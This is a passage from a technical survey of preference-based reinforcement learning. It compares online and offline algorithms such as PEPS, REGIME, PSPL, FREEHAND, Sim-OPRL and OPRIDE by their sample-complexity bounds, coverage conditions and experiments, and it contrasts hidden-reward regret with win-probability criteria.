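Xu and colleagues compare the two versions of PEPS by the first term of each step count. By that measure, the open-ended version needs S/H = 4 times as many comparisons and saves a factor of H/ε in steps, which is 50 for ε = 0.1. But the actual saving at ε = 0.1 is only about a fifth, because both versions share the term S⁴AH³/ε, the 400 million steps EULER needs to learn to reach the states. This shared term is the larger of the two in the fixed-accuracy version whenever ε is above 1/S (0.05 here), and in the open-ended version whenever ε is above 1/(S²H) (0.0005 here). Logarithms increase its weight further because they enter it cubed, which multiplies it by about 1,200 for δ = 0.05.

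The open-ended version becomes attractive only for small ε. At ε = 0.1, its 300,000 extra comparisons save 98 million steps, or about 330 steps per comparison. At ε = 0.01, each extra comparison saves about 3,300 steps. In a fast simulation a few thousand steps cost almost nothing, and the fixed-accuracy version is the better choice. For a robot that takes one step per second, 330 steps are five and a half minutes, and a person can usually compare two short trajectories in less time than that. (The robot would also need almost 13 years for 402 million steps, so neither version would be much use to its owner if the bounds were accurate predictions.)

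Lower bounds carried over from learning with numerical rewards show that at least SA/ε² comparisons and HSA/ε² steps are unavoidable. In the example at ε = 0.1, that is 4,000 comparisons and 20,000 steps. The fixed-accuracy version exceeds the lower bound on comparisons by a factor of H² = 25. By 2020, when PEPS appeared, the best upper bound for a learner with numerical rewards was also H²SA/ε² episodes, so one-bit answers need not be much worse than full scores. The gap in steps is larger, though it hardly matters to someone concerned only with annotators' wages. The open-ended version exceeds the lower bound on steps by a factor of HS = 100 in its first term, and by about 20,000 once the shared term is included.

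### Tests against learners built for low regret

Xu and colleagues tested PEPS in simulation against dueling posterior sampling (DPS) and EPMC, an older method that uses preferences in place of estimated action values. One environment was a 4 × 4 grid that the learner crosses by moving right or down, with rewards on three squares. The other was a randomly generated problem with 20 states and 5 steps. Simulated answers followed the logistic model, with either almost no noise or a lot.

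They point out that the baselines are not directly comparable, since both were designed to minimize regret rather than find an ε-optimal policy. To compare all three fairly, they gave each a fixed budget of episodes and then evaluated the policy it selected as best. The budgets ranged from two to eight episodes per non-final state, so at most 160 in the random problem.

PEPS did better than both baselines in both environments. In the random problem, its lead was larger than two standard deviations over 32 runs. In the grid, it found the exact best policy almost every time when answers were nearly noiseless, but the results of all three methods varied widely when answers were noisy. EPMC barely improved as its budget grew. According to the paper, the baselines did worse because they need good value estimates before they can explore efficiently, and with so few episodes they explore almost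 at random. PEPS instead forces the learner to try different actions in the states it reaches.

PEPS lost its advantage in the grid when answers became very noisy. In an additional test with a linear link, a reward difference equal to the highest possible total reward raised the probability of a correct answer from 50% to only 50.7%. PEPS then did about as well as the baselines in the grid, but it still outperformed them in the random problem.

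These results are weak evidence that a learner aiming at a good final policy should explore differently from one aiming at low regret. The researchers tuned the settings of PEPS but left those of DPS and EPMC at their defaults. They also tested a modified PEPS that replaced EULER with a simpler algorithm and made comparisons at whatever state the learner reached. The theorems do not cover this version, and their bounds would require tens of thousands of comparisons, while the experiments allowed a few dozen.

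### Collecting every trajectory before asking anyone

PEPS still needs people to compare trajectories while it runs, because their answers for late steps determine which actions it takes when it tests early ones. Zhan and colleagues propose REGIME, an algorithm that can collect all its trajectories first and have people compare them afterwards. They assume unknown transitions and rewards that are linear in d known features of the state and action.

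1. The learner explores the environment without any reward until it has a model of the transitions that is accurate on average for every policy. Other researchers had already developed methods for this.
2. Using the model, it computes the average features of each policy's trajectories. It picks the two policies whose features differ in the direction least covered by the pairs picked so far, adds them to its list, and repeats this N times.
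3. It runs the N pairs of policies and records the trajectories.
4. People compare the trajectories in each pair. They can all work at the same time.
5. The learner fits the weights to the answers by maximum likelihood and outputs the policy with the highest estimated value.

The learner can plan its questions in advance because, with linear rewards, the usefulness of a comparison depends mainly on the features of the two trajectories. The answer affects this usefulness only through the slope of the link function, for which the analysis assumes the worst case, κ.

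REGIME chooses which policies to run without considering how good they are. In the earlier example with policies A, B and C, it would compare B with C, the most uncertain pair. It has no human feedback at that stage, so it couldn't take C's poor quality into account, and that quality wouldn't matter anyway because nobody has to use C.

Zhan and colleagues compare their bound with the one they derive from Pacchiano and colleagues' regret guarantee. For a finite number of states and with the factors for H and for the sizes of features and weights left out, the two algorithms need

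| | Pairs of trajectories | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² |
| REGIME | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² | κ²d²/ε² |

The term S²Ad comes from learning the transitions. If an algorithm requests a comparison in every round, this term also enters its comparison count, although the answers give no information about the transitions. With 100 states, 10 actions, 5 features, κ = 5 and ε = 0.1, REGIME needs 62,500 comparisons, while the algorithm that requests one every round needs about 50 million. Both need about 50 million pairs of trajectories.

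The saving is much smaller when there are no useful features, so that d = SA. For the problem with 20 states and 2 actions, REGIME then needs 4 million comparisons instead of 7.2 million. PEPS needs 100,000 on the same scale, but it requires the stronger assumptions about preferences. These figures also leave out factors that matter, such as the H⁵ in REGIME's theorem, which is 3,125 for H = 5.

The choice of pairs does not depend on the reward, so a designer who wants to learn a second group's preferences can show them the same pairs without collecting new trajectories. In a variant for linear MDPs, the number of trajectories does not depend on the number of states, but it includes a term that grows at least as fast as d⁵.

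Since κ can be exponential in the largest trajectory reward, the κ² factor can make the number of comparisons REGIME needs impractically large for long episodes. Zhan and colleagues therefore also study comparisons of two single actions in the same state. They assume that people judge an action by its advantage, meaning how much less reward it leads to than the best action when all later decisions are optimal. κ then depends on the most reward that one wrong action can lose. Suppose an episode has 10 steps, each worth up to 1, and no single mistake loses more than 1. Then κ is about 22,000 for whole trajectories and about 5 for single actions, so κ² falls from about 485 million to about 26. However, people must foresee how an optimal policy would continue from each action, which is harder than judging two trajectories they can watch to the end.

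REGIME has the same computational problem as Pacchiano and colleagues' method, because finding the least covered pair means searching over pairs of policies. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses randomized exploration to keep the computation manageable. One version of its algorithm collects trajectory pairs in batches and picks the most informative for people to compare in parallel. The paper proves bounds on both the regret and the last policy, so a designer can have cheap, parallel labelling without giving up a regret guarantee.

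### Starting from old comparisons

All these algorithms start with no preference data, but a company tuning a generative model often already has a large set of comparisons. Agnihotri and colleagues propose Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL) for a learner that has such a dataset and also runs K online episodes.

PSPL starts with prior distributions over the reward weights and the transitions, and updates both with the old data. The recorded trajectories show how often each action led to each state. The old answers show which rewards are plausible, and PSPL gives them more weight the higher its estimate of the rater's competence. If the rater generated the trajectories, they are also evidence about the rewards, because a competent person tends to do things that earn a high reward.

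From there PSPL learns almost exactly as DPS does. In each online episode, it draws twice at random from the updated distributions, runs the best policy for each draw, and obtains one comparison. After K episodes, it outputs the policy that is best for the most probable rewards and transitions.

The DPS paper proposed and analyzed this loop for low regret. PSPL differs from DPS in its starting point, its model of the rater and its final output, but it has no added mechanism for exploring policies that a low-regret learner would avoid. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that the two goals call for different kinds of exploration. PSPL also queries the rater after every episode, although Agnihotri and colleagues justify their setting partly on the grounds that querying people during training is infeasible in practice.

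For a fixed number of old comparisons, their theorem gives a simple regret of order √(S²AH³/K), ignoring logarithms. Reaching a gap of ε therefore takes on the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes. The reward per step can be as high as 1 here, so an error of 0.1 on Xu and colleagues' scale corresponds to 0.5 in a problem with 5 steps. With 20 states and 2 actions, this gives 400,000 episodes with one comparison each, the same as the open-ended version of PEPS.

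But the published proof does not establish this rate. At one point it relies on every state-action pair receiving more than 4H expected visits in every episode, which is impossible because an episode has only H steps. It also bounds the errors due to the estimated transitions but omits the error in the estimated reward, which the learner has to infer from comparisons.

The theorem's treatment of the old data is doubtful too. It multiplies the bound by a factor that shrinks exponentially with N, the number of old comparisons, and otherwise depends mainly on the rater. With N = 1,000 and a perfect rater, the formula puts the example's gap under 10⁻⁵⁰ after one online episode. That can't be true of every data set, because if all the old trajectories begin with the same action, no number of comparisons between them can show where a different first action would have led. Agnihotri and colleagues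 say that poor coverage makes the bound worse, but the formula has no term for coverage. The formula also gives a less knowledgeable rater a lower error rate, apparently because of a sign error.

The experiments are better evidence for PSPL. The tested version approximates the random draws by refitting its model to randomly reweighted data. Agnihotri and colleagues compared it with DPS and with the method of Pacchiano and colleagues in two standard environments. In RiverSwim the learner swims against a current to reach a large reward, and in MountainCar a weak car builds up momentum to climb a hill. PSPL and DPS both started with the same 1,000 old comparisons. The method of Pacchiano and colleagues cannot use such data and started with none, so the comparison with it is less informative.

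PSPL did better than both, though each setting had only five runs. Its simple regret fell as the set of old comparisons grew and as the rater became more competent, and with enough data even a mediocre rater helped a lot. PSPL kept its lead when the researchers gave it wrong values for the rater's competence. This matters because one of the two competence parameters, how well the rater knows the true reward, is practically impossible to estimate from a single data set. PSPL also kept its lead when the simulated rater always chose the higher-scoring trajectory instead of following the logistic model.

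A final experiment applied PSPL to image generation. A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise in 50 steps, which the researchers treated as a trajectory. The old comparisons were 50,000 human judgements from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset in which people chose between two images for the same prompt. PSPL's final images scored higher than those of DPS, and training took 3.7 hours rather than 3.5.

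In the online phase of this experiment, a formula combining two automatic quality scores compared the images in place of people, and the same formula graded the final images. PSPL ran for 100,000 episodes on each group of similar prompts, with a comparison in every episode. Each group therefore used more than three times as many comparisons as the roughly 30,000 pieces of human feedback used to train InstructGPT.

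## What can be asked of a learner with a fixed data set

Cumulative regret has no meaning for a learner that receives a finished set of trajectories and comparisons, because such a learner plays no policies. If a hospital treated 10,000 patients with a policy whose gap was 0.5, its doctors incurred a total loss of 5,000. That loss is the same for every learner that later studies the records, so it can't help anyone choose between learners.

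Losses resume when somebody uses the policy that the learner outputs. If its gap is 0.1 and the hospital treats M more patients with it, the further loss, or future regret, is 0.1M. The learner doesn't control M, so anyone who wants low future regret should ask for a small final gap. This agrees with Kausik and colleagues' preference for sample complexity when engineers collect comparisons only once. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, still use the word "regret" for the difference in value between a chosen policy and the one their algorithm outputs, and acknowledge that this is an abuse of notation.

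An online learner can usually shrink its final gap by collecting more data, but with a fixed data set, even unlimited records of the same kind may not be enough. Suppose episodes last one step, there are two actions, a and b, and whoever collected the data always chose a. Every comparison is then between a and a, and the answers are coin flips. The data look the same whether b is worth 1 more than a or 1 less. A learner that outputs b with probability p has a gap of 1 − p if b is better and p if b is worse, so one of these gaps is at least 1/2, however many records there are. An online learner would learn which action is better by playing b a few times and asking for comparisons with a.

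No PAC guarantee can therefore hold for every fixed data set. It needs a condition on what the data contain.

### How well the data cover a policy

The usual condition limits a concentrability coefficient, a number that grows as the data become less representative of a target policy. The simplest version, C_tr, is the largest value, over all trajectories, of the probability that the target policy produces the trajectory divided by the probability that it appears in the data. C_tr equals 1 if the target policy produced the data, and it is infinite if the target policy can produce a trajectory that never appears in the data.

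Theorists who study learners with numerical rewards usually need only a per-step version, C_st, which compares how often each combination of state and action occurs at a given step under the target policy and in the data. C_tr can be much larger. Suppose the recorded policy flips a coin between left and right at each of 10 steps, while the target policy always goes left. At each step the ratio is 1 divided by 1/2, so C_st = 2. But only one recorded trajectory in 1,024 goes left all ten times, so C_tr = 1,024. Zhan and colleagues, who propose FREEHAND, an algorithm for fixed data sets, show that C_tr can be as large as C_st to the power H.

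Zhan and colleagues also prove that a small C_st is not enough when people compare whole trajectories, even if the reward is a sum over steps. In a two-step example, either left earns 1 at each step and right earns nothing, or the reverse. The data contain only left-right and right-left trajectories, in equal numbers. Both earn 1 in either case, so people are equally likely to prefer either trajectory, and the learner can't find out which direction is rewarded. The best policy goes the same way twice and earns 2, and whatever policy the learner outputs, it falls short of the best by at least 1 in one of the two cases. Yet each action appears in half of the records at each step, so C_st is only 2. A learner that saw a numerical reward after each step would need just one record. Zhan and colleagues believe theirs was the first proof of such a separation between learning from rewards and learning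 from comparisons with fixed data.

Trajectory frequencies can also make the data look worse than they are, because a learner that assumes something about the reward can generalize from one trajectory to another. Zhan and colleagues therefore define a coefficient C_r that depends on the reward functions the learner considers possible. For each such function r, take its error in the difference between two trajectories, meaning the true difference in reward minus the difference according to r. Then C_r is the largest value, over all r, of

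(average error between a target trajectory and a reference trajectory) / (root-mean-square error between the two trajectories in a recorded pair).

The reference trajectories come from a fixed distribution, usually one of the two that supplied the recorded pairs. C_r is large if some reward function fits the recorded pairs well but is badly wrong about the target policy. With the usual choice of reference, C_r is at most the square root of C_tr and can be much smaller. In the coin-flip example, if the learner knows that the reward is a sum over the ten steps, C_r² is at most 5. Each step varies independently in the records, so the records contain information about going left at step 3 whatever happened at the other nine steps. In the left-right example, C_r is infinite because a reward function with the directions reversed fits the recorded pairs perfectly.

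### Choosing by the worst case

A learner can fail if it takes the obvious approach of fitting a reward function by maximum likelihood and outputting the policy that scores highest under it. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jiao and Jordan, 2023) proves this, and also proves that a pessimistic version of the approach achieves a near-optimal rate if the data have suitable coverage.

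Options with little data can lead the learner to a bad choice. Suppose a is the best of three actions, and the data compare it with b thousands of times but with c only once. The true reward of c is 1 lower than that of a. The person picks c with a probability of 27%, and if that happens, maximum likelihood puts the reward of c as far above that of a as the model allows. The learner then outputs c and has a gap of 1. More comparisons between a and b do not lower this 27% risk.

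FREEHAND avoids the mistake by evaluating how bad each policy could be. In the simplest version, the transition probabilities are known, and the learner proceeds as follows.

1. It fits a reward function to the comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. It keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a certain threshold of the best. The threshold is wide enough that the true reward function stays in this confidence set with probability at least 1 − δ.
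3. It gives each policy a score under each of these functions, namely the policy's value minus the average reward of the reference trajectories. The lowest of these scores is the policy's worst-case score.
4. It outputs the policy with the highest worst-case score.

In the example, the single answer has a probability of 27% under a reward function that makes c worse than a by 1, and 73% under one that makes c better than a by 1. The ratio of these probabilities is less than 3, which is far too small to exclude the first function, so c keeps a poor worst-case score and the learner outputs a.

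The proof of the guarantee is short. Suppose the confidence set contains the true reward function. Then the true score of the output policy is at least its worst-case score, which in turn is at least the worst-case score of the target policy, because the learner picked the highest. The output policy can therefore trail the target policy by at most

(true score of the target policy) − (worst-case score of the target policy).

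Only the target policy appears in this expression, so it doesn't matter how well the data cover the policy that the learner ends up with. The reward function behind the worst-case score fits the data almost as well as the best one does. Its error on recorded pairs is therefore at most of order κ√(D/N), where N is the number of comparisons and D measures the size of the class of reward functions. For rewards that are linear in d features, D is about d. Multiplying by C_r turns the error on recorded pairs into an error on the target policy, so the output policy comes within ε of the target once N is of order

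C_r²κ²D/ε².

In the coin-flip example with a total reward between 0 and 1, κ is about 5 and D is about 10. For ε = 0.1, this gives 5 × 25 × 10/0.01 = 125,000 comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. Zhan and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any limit C on C_tr and any large N, there are problems on which every learner has an expected gap of at least order √((C − 1)/N). Some dependence on coverage is therefore unavoidable. For linear rewards, their result matches that of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithms.

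If the learner doesn't know the transitions, it builds a confidence set for them as well and takes the worst case over both sets. This adds an error that also shrinks like 1/√N and scales with the product of H, the largest trajectory reward, and a coverage coefficient for the transitions. Per-step coverage is enough for this part because the data include every transition separately, whereas each comparison yields a single label for whole trajectories.

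Asking people to compare single actions instead of whole trajectories can remove the need for trajectory coverage. In the left-right example, people could compare left with right at each step. Zhan and colleagues prove a guarantee for such comparisons, which requires the data to cover the states that the best policy visits and the actions available there. The learner does not need pessimism and can take the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state. The guarantee assumes that near-ties between the best action and the others are rare, and that people judge actions by their advantage, as in the single-action version of REGIME.

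### The best policy or the best one the data cover

When the target is the optimal policy, the guarantee is ordinary ε-optimality. FREEHAND runs the same way whatever the target is, so its output satisfies the bounds for all targets at once, and a designer doesn't need to know which target the data cover well.

Suppose the best policy has a value of 1.0 but the data cover it poorly, with C_r² = 1,000. Another policy has a value of 0.9 and C_r² = 2. With κ = 5 and D = 10 as before, and constants and logarithms again omitted, the output policy is guaranteed at least the following values.

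| Comparisons | From the best policy | From the covered policy |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | no guarantee | 0.83 |
| 1 million | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 10 million | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 100 million | 0.95 | 0.90 |

With up to 10 million comparisons, the less ambitious target gives the stronger guarantee. If C_r were infinite for the best policy, the guarantee would stay just under 0.90 no matter how much data of this kind were added. A fixed data set can therefore support a guarantee of being within ε of the best policy that the data cover, even where it cannot support ε-optimality. This criterion is less precise than it sounds, though, because coverage is a matter of degree and which policy counts as the best one covered depends on N.

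A target policy needs no coverage condition if it generated the reference trajectories. Its score is then zero under every reward function, and so is its worst-case score. When the transitions are known, the output policy is therefore at least as good as the policy that generated the data, with probability at least 1 − δ. For this reason, Zhan and colleagues recommend choosing the reference distribution from the data.

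The example where nobody ever tried b shows the drawback of pessimism. A pessimistic learner outputs a, which leaves a gap of 1 if b is better. Flipping a coin between a and b would limit the gap to 1/2, but if b is worse, the coin flip does 1/2 worse than the doctors who produced the records. Pessimism protects against doing worse than current practice but may miss an improvement. This seems right in a hospital, though someone choosing a film to recommend could reasonably prefer the coin flip.

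### Algorithms that people can run

FREEHAND is hard to run because its last two steps search over policies and, for each policy, over all reward functions in the confidence set. Zhan and colleagues concede this and suggest replacing the set with a penalty in practice. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) avoids explicit confidence sets with an algorithm named APPO, which treats the problem as a game between a policy and a model. Wang and Zhou object that APPO requires an additional model of the value function and that its bound contains a term of order 1/ε⁴, so halving ε can take sixteen times as much data instead of four times.

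Wang and Zhou's algorithm, Model-based Conservative Planning (MCP), first fits a reward function and transition probabilities by maximum likelihood. It then repeats two steps for T rounds. The first step searches for a reward function and transition probabilities under which the current policy does poorly relative to the reference trajectories, with a penalty for departing from the fitted model on the recorded data. The second step shifts the policy towards actions that do well in this unfavourable model. MCP outputs a uniform mixture of the T policies.

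The theorem covers any target policy whose coverage coefficients for rewards and transitions are finite, and the amount of data required grows as 1/ε². But it is weaker than FREEHAND's in two respects. Its penalty weights depend on how well the data cover the target policy, which nobody knows in advance. Its bound also includes a term for how far the intermediate policies depart from the data, so if one of these policies leads to states with few records, the bound can become useless even when the data cover the target policy well.

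Wang and Zhou tested MCP on eight robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, a standard benchmark, with 500 and with 1,000 comparisons per task. MCP had the best average rank of the six methods, 2.25 compared with 2.81 for APPO. They describe this as the best mean performance, but the published success rates average about 51% for MCP and 55% for APPO. MCP succeeded 99% of the time at opening a drawer but only 11% of the time at sweeping with 500 comparisons, where a baseline with an ordinary reward model reached 87%. The study used three runs per setting and copied its baseline figures from other papers, so it provides modest evidence that MCP works but hardly any that it works better than APPO.

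### New comparisons for old trajectories

Pace and colleagues study the middle case, in which the recorded trajectories are fixed but the learner can request N_p new comparisons. These comparisons improve its estimate of the reward but not of the transitions.

Their criterion therefore applies only to target gaps ε of at least ε_T, the gap that would remain if the learner knew the true reward but had to plan pessimistically with transitions estimated from the records. A way of choosing questions is (ε, δ, N_p)-correct if, after N_p comparisons, the output policy has a gap of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every ε ≥ ε_T. Taken literally, this includes ε = ε_T, for which their rate would require infinitely many comparisons, so it is more sensible to read the target as somewhat above ε_T.

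Pace and colleagues show with a counterexample that ε_T is not formally a lower bound. Two actions, x and y, each lead to a good state worth 1 or a bad one worth 0. The true probability of reaching the good state is 80% for x and 40% for y. The estimates from the records are 50% for both, with an uncertainty of 40 points for x and 10 for y. A pessimistic learner given the rewards compares the worst cases, 10% and 40%, and picks y, so ε_T is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. A learner with no information about the rewards assigns both actions a worst case of zero. If it breaks the tie in favour of x, its gap is zero, which is below ε_T, but only by luck.

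The learner must also decide which trajectories to ask about. An existing method, OPRL, picks pairs from the records, either at random or where its reward models disagree most about the answer. Pace and colleagues prove that with this method the gap is at most of order

H·R_max·C_T·√(D_T/N_o) + ακ·C_R·√(D_R/N_p).

Here N_o is the number of recorded transitions, R_max the largest trajectory reward, and D_T and D_R the sizes of the classes of transitions and rewards. C_T and C_R measure how well the records cover the best policy for each purpose. The factor α is 1 for random pairs and at most 1 for uncertain ones. (Confusingly, the paper also writes ε_T for the first term, which is an upper bound on the gap that the definition calls ε_T.)

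Their own method, Sim-OPRL, asks about trajectories that never happened:

1. The learner estimates the transitions from the records and notes where the estimate is unreliable.
2. It lists the policies that would be best for at least one reward function that still fits the answers, assuming unfavourable transitions wherever the estimate is unreliable.
3. From this list, it picks the two policies whose comparison is most uncertain.
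4. It simulates one trajectory from each and asks the person which is better.

Pacchiano and colleagues use a similar list to keep losses low. Sim-OPRL's learner causes no losses, but the list keeps it from asking about policies it will never output. The person's answer depends only on the reward of the trajectory they see, so it is still good evidence about the reward even if the simulation is inaccurate. Because the questions concern policies the learner might output, C_R disappears from the bound, and the number of comparisons needed for a gap of ε is of order log(1/δ)/(ε − ε_T)².

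If an action b appears in no record, the learner can solve this problem by asking a person to compare it with a, provided that b has no consequences beyond its own step. The comparison isn't useful if b leads to states that the records don't describe.

In the experiments, the answers to the comparisons came from each environment's true reward function. Pace and colleagues counted how many comparisons each method needed, on average over six runs, to come within 20 points of the best policy on a scale from 0 to 100. The online method in the last column is allowed to run its candidate policies in the real environment.

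| Environment | OPRL, uncertain pairs | Sim-OPRL | Online method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| MiniGrid-FourRooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah-Random | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis simulation | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Choosing pairs at random took 32 to 108 comparisons in the first four environments, more than choosing uncertain pairs in each. The largest ratio is in the Star MDP, a small problem in which every recorded trajectory passes through a state with a negative reward. Both trajectories in every recorded comparison include this penalty, so the answers reveal little about it, whereas a simulated trajectory can avoid that state. In the sepsis simulation, which models patients with a severe reaction to infection, the online method needed a third as many comparisons as Sim-OPRL because it could improve its estimate of the transitions as it went.

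Further tests in the Star MDP support the theory's account of the two errors. With few recorded trajectories, the learner needed many more comparisons or never reached the target. Removing the pessimism about transitions lowered the value of the output policy. Records from a nearly optimal policy were the most useful, but records from an optimal one were worse because they were too alike for comparisons to reveal much about the reward. The theorems don't strictly apply to the tested program, because it approximates the confidence sets with five models trained on different samples of the data, and the user has to set the strength of the pessimism by hand.

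### When further comparisons stop helping

Suppose the records leave an error of ε_T = 0.08 and the error from the reward estimate is 2/√N_p. The bound on the gap then falls as N_p grows.

| New comparisons | Error from the reward | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.280 |
| 400 | 0.100 | 0.180 |
| 1,600 | 0.050 | 0.130 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| 40,000 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| 1 million | 0.002 | 0.082 |

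Most of the improvement in the bound comes from the first 1,600 comparisons. Going from 10,000 to 40,000 improves it by 0.01. Collecting four times as many trajectories instead would halve ε_T from 0.08 to 0.04 and improve the bound by 0.04, if the new trajectories cover the best policy as well as the old ones did. With ε_T at 0.08, the learner needs (2/0.02)² = 10,000 comparisons for a target of ε = 0.1, and no number of comparisons can guarantee a target of 0.08 or less. If ε_T were 0.05, the learner would need 1,600 comparisons for the target of 0.1.

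Sample complexity in this setting therefore depends on the trajectories the learner already has, and any statement of how many comparisons it needs must include a description of them. A hospital at the bottom of the table should spend its money on better records rather than on annotators.

### A regret sum inside a proof about the final policy

Regret can still appear in the mathematics even when it is not the performance criterion. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also aim to learn a good final policy from recorded trajectories and a small number of new comparisons. Their setting has no fixed last step. Rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, and 1/(1 − γ) plays roughly the role of H.

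In the version analyzed, the learner keeps a set of return functions (rewards for whole trajectories) that fit the answers. For each function, it finds the policy with the highest value under a pessimistic estimate made from the records. It then picks the two of these policies whose difference in value is most uncertain and asks for a comparison of one trajectory from each. After K questions, it outputs a uniform mixture of the 2K policies it has picked.

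The proof adds up half the gaps of both policies over the K questions, which is exactly the averaged form of dueling regret. Yang and colleagues show that this sum is at most

A√K + 5K·E,

where A collects the factors for the difficulty of learning rewards from comparisons and E is the error in values due to the limited records. As a regret guarantee this would be a failure, because the second term grows linearly. But the gap of the mixture is the sum divided by K, or A/√K + 5E. With A = 2 and E = 0.01, the sum is at most 700 after 10,000 questions and 52,000 after a million, while the bound on the gap falls from 0.07 to 0.052. It approaches a floor that only more records can lower, much as in the hospital's table. The policies in the sum are merely sources of questions, and the sum is a convenient way to bound an average.

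The main theorem assumes that the learner can run the chosen policies to obtain trajectories, which a learner with a fixed data set can't do. A variant for questions about recorded trajectories adds a third error term, which shrinks as the records grow and depends on how well they cover the states that the best policy visits. Yang and colleagues omit the proof of this term, and the left-right example suggests that it can't hold as stated, because the records there cover every state perfectly and still no amount of data leads to the better policy. Zhan and colleagues' lower bound supports this, so the variant probably needs the records to cover trajectories rather than only states.

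In the experiments, OPRIDE does use recorded pairs of trajectories. It trains several reward models and a value function for each, then requests a comparison of the pair whose difference in value varies most across these functions. When it computes the final policy, it discounts the future more heavily where the value estimates vary a lot, which is a form of pessimism. With 10 comparisons per task, OPRIDE averaged 65 on ten Meta-World tasks, against 57 for the best of the older methods and 30 for OPRL. The choice of pairs made a large difference on some tasks. On one where a robot inserts a peg, OPRIDE scored 79, while a version that picked pairs at random scored 14 and one that picked them by disagreement among the reward models scored 10.

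Yang and colleagues also tested how much a fixed data set can contribute without any comparisons. They gave the same offline algorithm a reward of zero everywhere, so it could learn only from the recorded behavior. On a task where a robot pushes an object, it scored 57.5, while OPRIDE with its 10 comparisons scored 59.1. On a sweeping task, it scored 29 and OPRIDE scored 78.5.

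## Hidden reward or the chance of winning a comparison

The losses discussed so far are losses of hidden reward. Since nobody observes that reward, a theorist could instead count how often a policy loses comparisons. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) defines regret this way.

Write T(π, π′) for the probability that a person prefers a random trajectory from π to one from π′. A learner that runs π¹_k and π²_k in round k has a win-probability regret over K rounds of

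the sum over k = 1, …, K of [T(π_w, π¹_k) − 1/2] + [T(π_w, π²_k) − 1/2],

where π_w is a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. Chen and colleagues assume that such a policy exists. If π_w beats some policy 70% of the time, each run of that policy adds 0.2, and no run can add more than 0.5. The definition contains neither rewards nor a link function.

### When the better policy loses

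The two units can rank policies differently. In an example from Xu and colleagues, policy 1 earns 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, while policy 2 always earns 0.01. Policy 1's value is therefore 0.1, ten times that of policy 2. But if people never make mistakes when comparing outcomes, policy 1 wins only when it earns 1, which is 10% of the time. Policy 2 therefore has no win-probability regret, even though its expected hidden reward is 0.09 lower. Each time the learner runs policy 1, which has the higher expected hidden reward, the win-probability regret grows by 0.4.

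Hidden reward and the chance of winning a comparison favor the same policy again when people's answers are noisy enough. If people answer according to the logistic link σ, applied to the reward difference divided by a temperature c, policy 1 wins with probability 0.1·σ(0.99/c) + 0.9·σ(−0.01/c).

| Temperature c | Policy 1 wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.045 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 34% |
| no noise | 10% |

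At c = 1, the link function is nearly linear over the reward differences that occur, so an advantage of 0.99 raises the probability of winning about 90 times as much as an advantage of 0.01. Without noise, either advantage guarantees a win, so win probability no longer reflects the size of the advantage. Win probability can therefore be a worse guide to value when raters are more careful.

With three policies, there may be no winner, because each can lose to another more than half the time. Xu and colleagues prove this with a two-step problem and noiseless answers. Policy X earns 1 with probability 20% and 0.01 otherwise, Y always earns 0.02, and Z earns 0.5 with probability 60% and nothing otherwise. Y beats X 80% of the time, X beats Z 52% of the time, and Z beats Y 60% of the time. Yet Z has the highest value, 0.3, compared with 0.208 for X and 0.02 for Y. If people's answers instead follow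 the logistic link with c = 1, the cycle disappears, and Z beats X 52% of the time and Y 57% of the time.

### A mixture that no policy beats

A learner that is allowed to randomize can avoid the cycle. Suppose it picks X with probability 5/21, Y with probability 1/21 and Z with probability 15/21 at the start of each episode. This mixture wins exactly half the time against each of the three policies, and therefore against any mixture of them.

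Such a policy is a von Neumann winner. In a game where two players each choose a policy and the player whose trajectory the person prefers wins, it guarantees at least an even chance of winning. The minimax theorem ensures that a von Neumann winner exists if players may randomize. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, point out that this makes the assumption of Chen and colleagues harmless, since π_w may be a randomized policy.

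But once π_w is a mixture, win-probability regret can be far too lenient. In the example, the mixture wins exactly half its comparisons with X, so a learner can run X forever with zero regret, even though Y beats X 80% of the time. Wang and colleagues use a stricter measure, the duality gap. For a single policy, the gap is twice the amount by which its strongest opponent's chance of beating it exceeds 1/2. An ε-approximate von Neumann winner has a duality gap of at most ε, which gives a PAC guarantee in units of win probability.

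| Policy | Value | Gap in hidden reward | Win-probability regret per run | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.208 | 0.092 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.020 | 0.280 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Z | 0.300 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Mixture | 0.265 | 0.035 | 0 | 0 |

The duality gap distinguishes the policies but still ranks Y above X, although Y has less than a tenth of X's value.

### Learning from wins alone

Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP), the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, adapts the method of Pacchiano and colleagues to win probabilities. The learner uses least squares to fit a model of the transitions and, instead of reward weights, a win-probability function for pairs of trajectories. It measures its uncertainty by the disagreement among the functions and models that fit the data nearly as well as the best ones. It then drops policies and picks the most uncertain pair as in the earlier method.

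The regret is at most of order √(d_P·H·K·C_P) + √(d_T·K·C_T), ignoring logarithms of K. Here d_P and d_T are the eluder dimensions of the classes of transitions and win probabilities, and C_P and C_T measure the sizes of those classes on a logarithmic scale.

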